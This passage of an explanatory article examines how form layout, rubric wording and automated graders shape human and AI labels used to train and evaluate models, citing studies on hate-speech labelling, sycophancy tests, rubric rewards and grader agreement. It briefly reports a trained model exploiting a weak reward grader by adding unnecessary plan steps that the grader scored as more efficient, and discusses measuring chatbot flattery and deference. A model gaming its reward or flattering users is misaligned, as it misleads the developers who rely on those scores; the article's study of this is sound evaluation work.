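*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with about 900 raters and 3,000 tweets. It randomly assigned raters to one of five versions of a form, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of changing the form. Raters decided whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. One version put both questions on a single screen. The others put them on separate screens in either order, or had raters answer one question for all their tweets before starting on the other.

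The share of tweets that raters labelled hateful or offensive varied considerably between the five forms. The researchers trained language models on each set of labels, and the models differed in accuracy and in what they predicted for the same tweets. This is stronger evidence than the OpenAI case that the way a developer collects ratings affects the trained model. Balagopalan and colleagues also found this effect when they trained models on feature labels and on rule labels. The researchers in the tweet study tested their models on labels from the same five forms and not on reference labels, so their results can't show which form brought raters closest to an intended meaning.

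### Graders that learn their standard from people

Many developers now use an automated grader to supply the reward and human ratings to check the grader. A misreading of the rubric can then enter through either the grader or the human ratings.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on one grader's reading. It tests social behaviour in chatbots, with separate criteria for "flattery tone" (unsolicited praise) and "deference" (going along with users' claims even when they are wrong or questionable), much as the invented rubric separates praise from endorsement. Claude Opus 4.6 helped to choose the test's questions, decided which criteria each question could test, and graded the answers. If it read "deference" too narrowly, the subtler cases could be missing from both the questions and the grades. Using another company's model for the final grading barely changed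 the ranking of chatbots, but that model graded questions Claude had already helped to choose.

That project only tests models. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses a grader to train one. The model writes research plans, and a copy of it from before the training grades each plan against the ten rubric items for its research goal. An item counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan follows all seven guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and cost-efficient. The reward is the share of items satisfied, minus a penalty for plans that are too long or badly formatted.

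Twenty-five machine-learning experts judged plans for 100 research goals. Their instructions told them to be strict and to mark an item as satisfied only if all seven conditions held. But the researchers found the experts "generally lenient" because they accepted items that a plan addressed imperfectly. The experts marked 79.8% of items as satisfied in the trained model's plans, while three automated graders, working on a larger set that included these goals, marked between 23% and 41% as satisfied. The graders agreed with the expert majority 89–98% of the time when it judged that a plan failed an item, but only 22–49% of the time when it judged that the plan satisfied the item.

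This looks like reversion, since "satisfied" in everyday speech can just mean that a plan deals with the matter. But the experts could also have been saving effort, since they had 45 minutes to make 140 checks (two plans, ten items and seven conditions) and compare the plans. The instructions to be as strict as possible may also have made the graders too harsh. Without reference labels, we can't tell from the low agreement (kappa between 0.10 and 0.25) whose reading was closer to the rule, and a developer who adjusted the graders to match the experts might be teaching them to ignore the rule.

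A further experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests that training on the looser reading would produce a noticeably different model. They trained a smaller model twice, once with the full rule and once with a reward that depended only on whether a plan addressed each item. Claude 4 Sonnet then graded both models' plans by the full rule. The model trained on that rule satisfied 29.7% of items and the other 19.8%, compared with 12.0% before training. The full-rule model should do better on this test because it was trained on the same rule, but language models also preferred it overall in 69% of cases when they compared the plans on the questions the experts had answered. On feasibility, they preferred it in only 29%.

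Feasibility was also a weakness of the main model. As training went on, the grader that supplied the reward gave the plans rising scores for cost-efficiency, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave them falling ones. The experts' ratings were closer to Claude's. They preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's 70.0% of the time overall, but only 36.4% of the time when asked which plan had fewer unnecessary steps and less needless complexity. Goel and colleagues think the grader was probably poor at judging efficiency. It may have misread the term or failed to detect superfluous steps, but either way the model learned to add them.

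Goel and colleagues compared three graders with the experts, but none of the three had supplied the reward. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, checked the grader they trained with. They took 100 solutions to mathematics problems from ten points in training, which is sensible because a model's answers change as it learns. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76.

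Their rubric also uses the word "satisfied" in a way that is easy to misread. Some items describe a common mistake, and the grader had to mark such an item "satisfied" if the solution *made* the mistake. A grader that read the word in its usual sense would penalize solutions for avoiding errors. A general misreading is unlikely, because the grader marked 24.2% of these items as satisfied in solutions with wrong final answers and only 2.5% in solutions with right ones. This check is possible because each math problem has a known answer. To run a similar check for "sycophantic", a developer would need reference labels on divergence items.

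### When the grader matches people better than people match each other

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems use financial data tools. Pairs of people scored 30 items on each of three criteria, from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each pair's average score with the score from the automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Criterion | Agreement between people (Krippendorff's alpha) | Grader and average human score (weighted kappa) |
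|---|---|---|
| Final answer quality | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Task relevance | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Logical progression | 0.98 | 0.86 |

On final answer quality, the grader appears to agree with people more than they agree with each other. The two columns use different coefficients, so the gap of 0.15 has no exact meaning, and 30 items is a small sample. On the other two criteria, the grader's figure is lower than the human one.

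A grader can match the average of two people's scores more closely than the two people match each other, even if it understands the criterion no better than they do. If one person usually gives 2 and the other 3, they disagree by a full point, while a grader that gives 2.5 is only half a point from each. Cao and colleagues offer this explanation, and also say that people weighed completeness, clarity and numerical accuracy differently. This suggests that "quality" combines several judgements that the rubric could separate.

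The researchers had the same model choose training data for other models by comparing pairs of attempts at a task. Its instructions for that job were different, with criteria such as correctness and completeness but no five-point scale. The human scores are therefore better evidence that the model is reliable at scoring than that it is reliable at choosing training data. A developer should check a grader with the exact instructions it will use in training.

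If the people misread the term, neither study's comparison with them can show whether a grader applies the intended meaning. Suppose the raters revert in the earlier example of 100 answers. A grader that also reverts will match them on all 100, while one that applies the definition perfectly will match them on only 80, so the developer would choose the grader that reverts. More agreement among graders would not help, since Han and Kim raised it without bringing the graders detectably closer to people. The developer needs to test the people against reference labels before using them to check the grader.

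### Changing a definition during a project

A developer will eventually find a misreading or change a policy, and by then it may have thousands of labels. For example, the developer of the "sycophantic" rubric might decide to exclude matters of taste, so that agreeing with a user about pineapple on pizza no longer counts.

Each label should include the version of the rubric used to produce it. The version should cover everything that can affect how raters read a term: the definitions, the worked examples, the set of available labels and, as Kern and colleagues' results suggest, the layout of the form. For an automated grader, it should also include the model and its instructions, because changing the grader can change the standard as much as rewriting the rubric would. When Cao and colleagues replaced Claude with a DeepSeek model and left the rubric unchanged, the top-ranked system's average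 score for factual correctness fell from 2.65 to 1.93 out of 5.

The developer should then have raters judge a sample of old answers again. Raters are inconsistent, so some labels will change whatever the rubric says. To measure the effect of the new wording, the developer can split the sample at random and have raters use the old rubric for one half and the new rubric for the other. If 10% of labels change in 400 answers under the old rubric and 16% change in another 400 under the new one, the new wording accounts for about 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 11. It helps to include extra answers that the changed line could affect, and some raters who never learned the old rubric.

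If nearly all the additional changes concern taste, the developer can relabel or drop those answers and keep the rest. If other labels have changed too, the new wording has had an effect its author didn't intend, and the developer needs to check the old labels more closely before reusing them.

Pooling all the comparisons without this step can undo the rule change. Suppose the old rule favours one answer, the new rule favours the other, and all raters follow their instructions perfectly. With 8,000 old comparisons and 2,000 new ones, 80% of the choices are wrong under the new rule, so the fitted difference is −1.39 and the reward model still scores the old rule's answer higher. With equal numbers, the difference is zero and the model learns no preference between the two answers.

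If the share of a chatbot's test answers rated sycophantic falls from 12% to 8% after the developer narrows the definition, the chatbot may not have changed. The developer should score the old and new chatbots under the same version of the rubric. This takes little work with an automated grader if the developer has kept the old answers and the grader's exact instructions.
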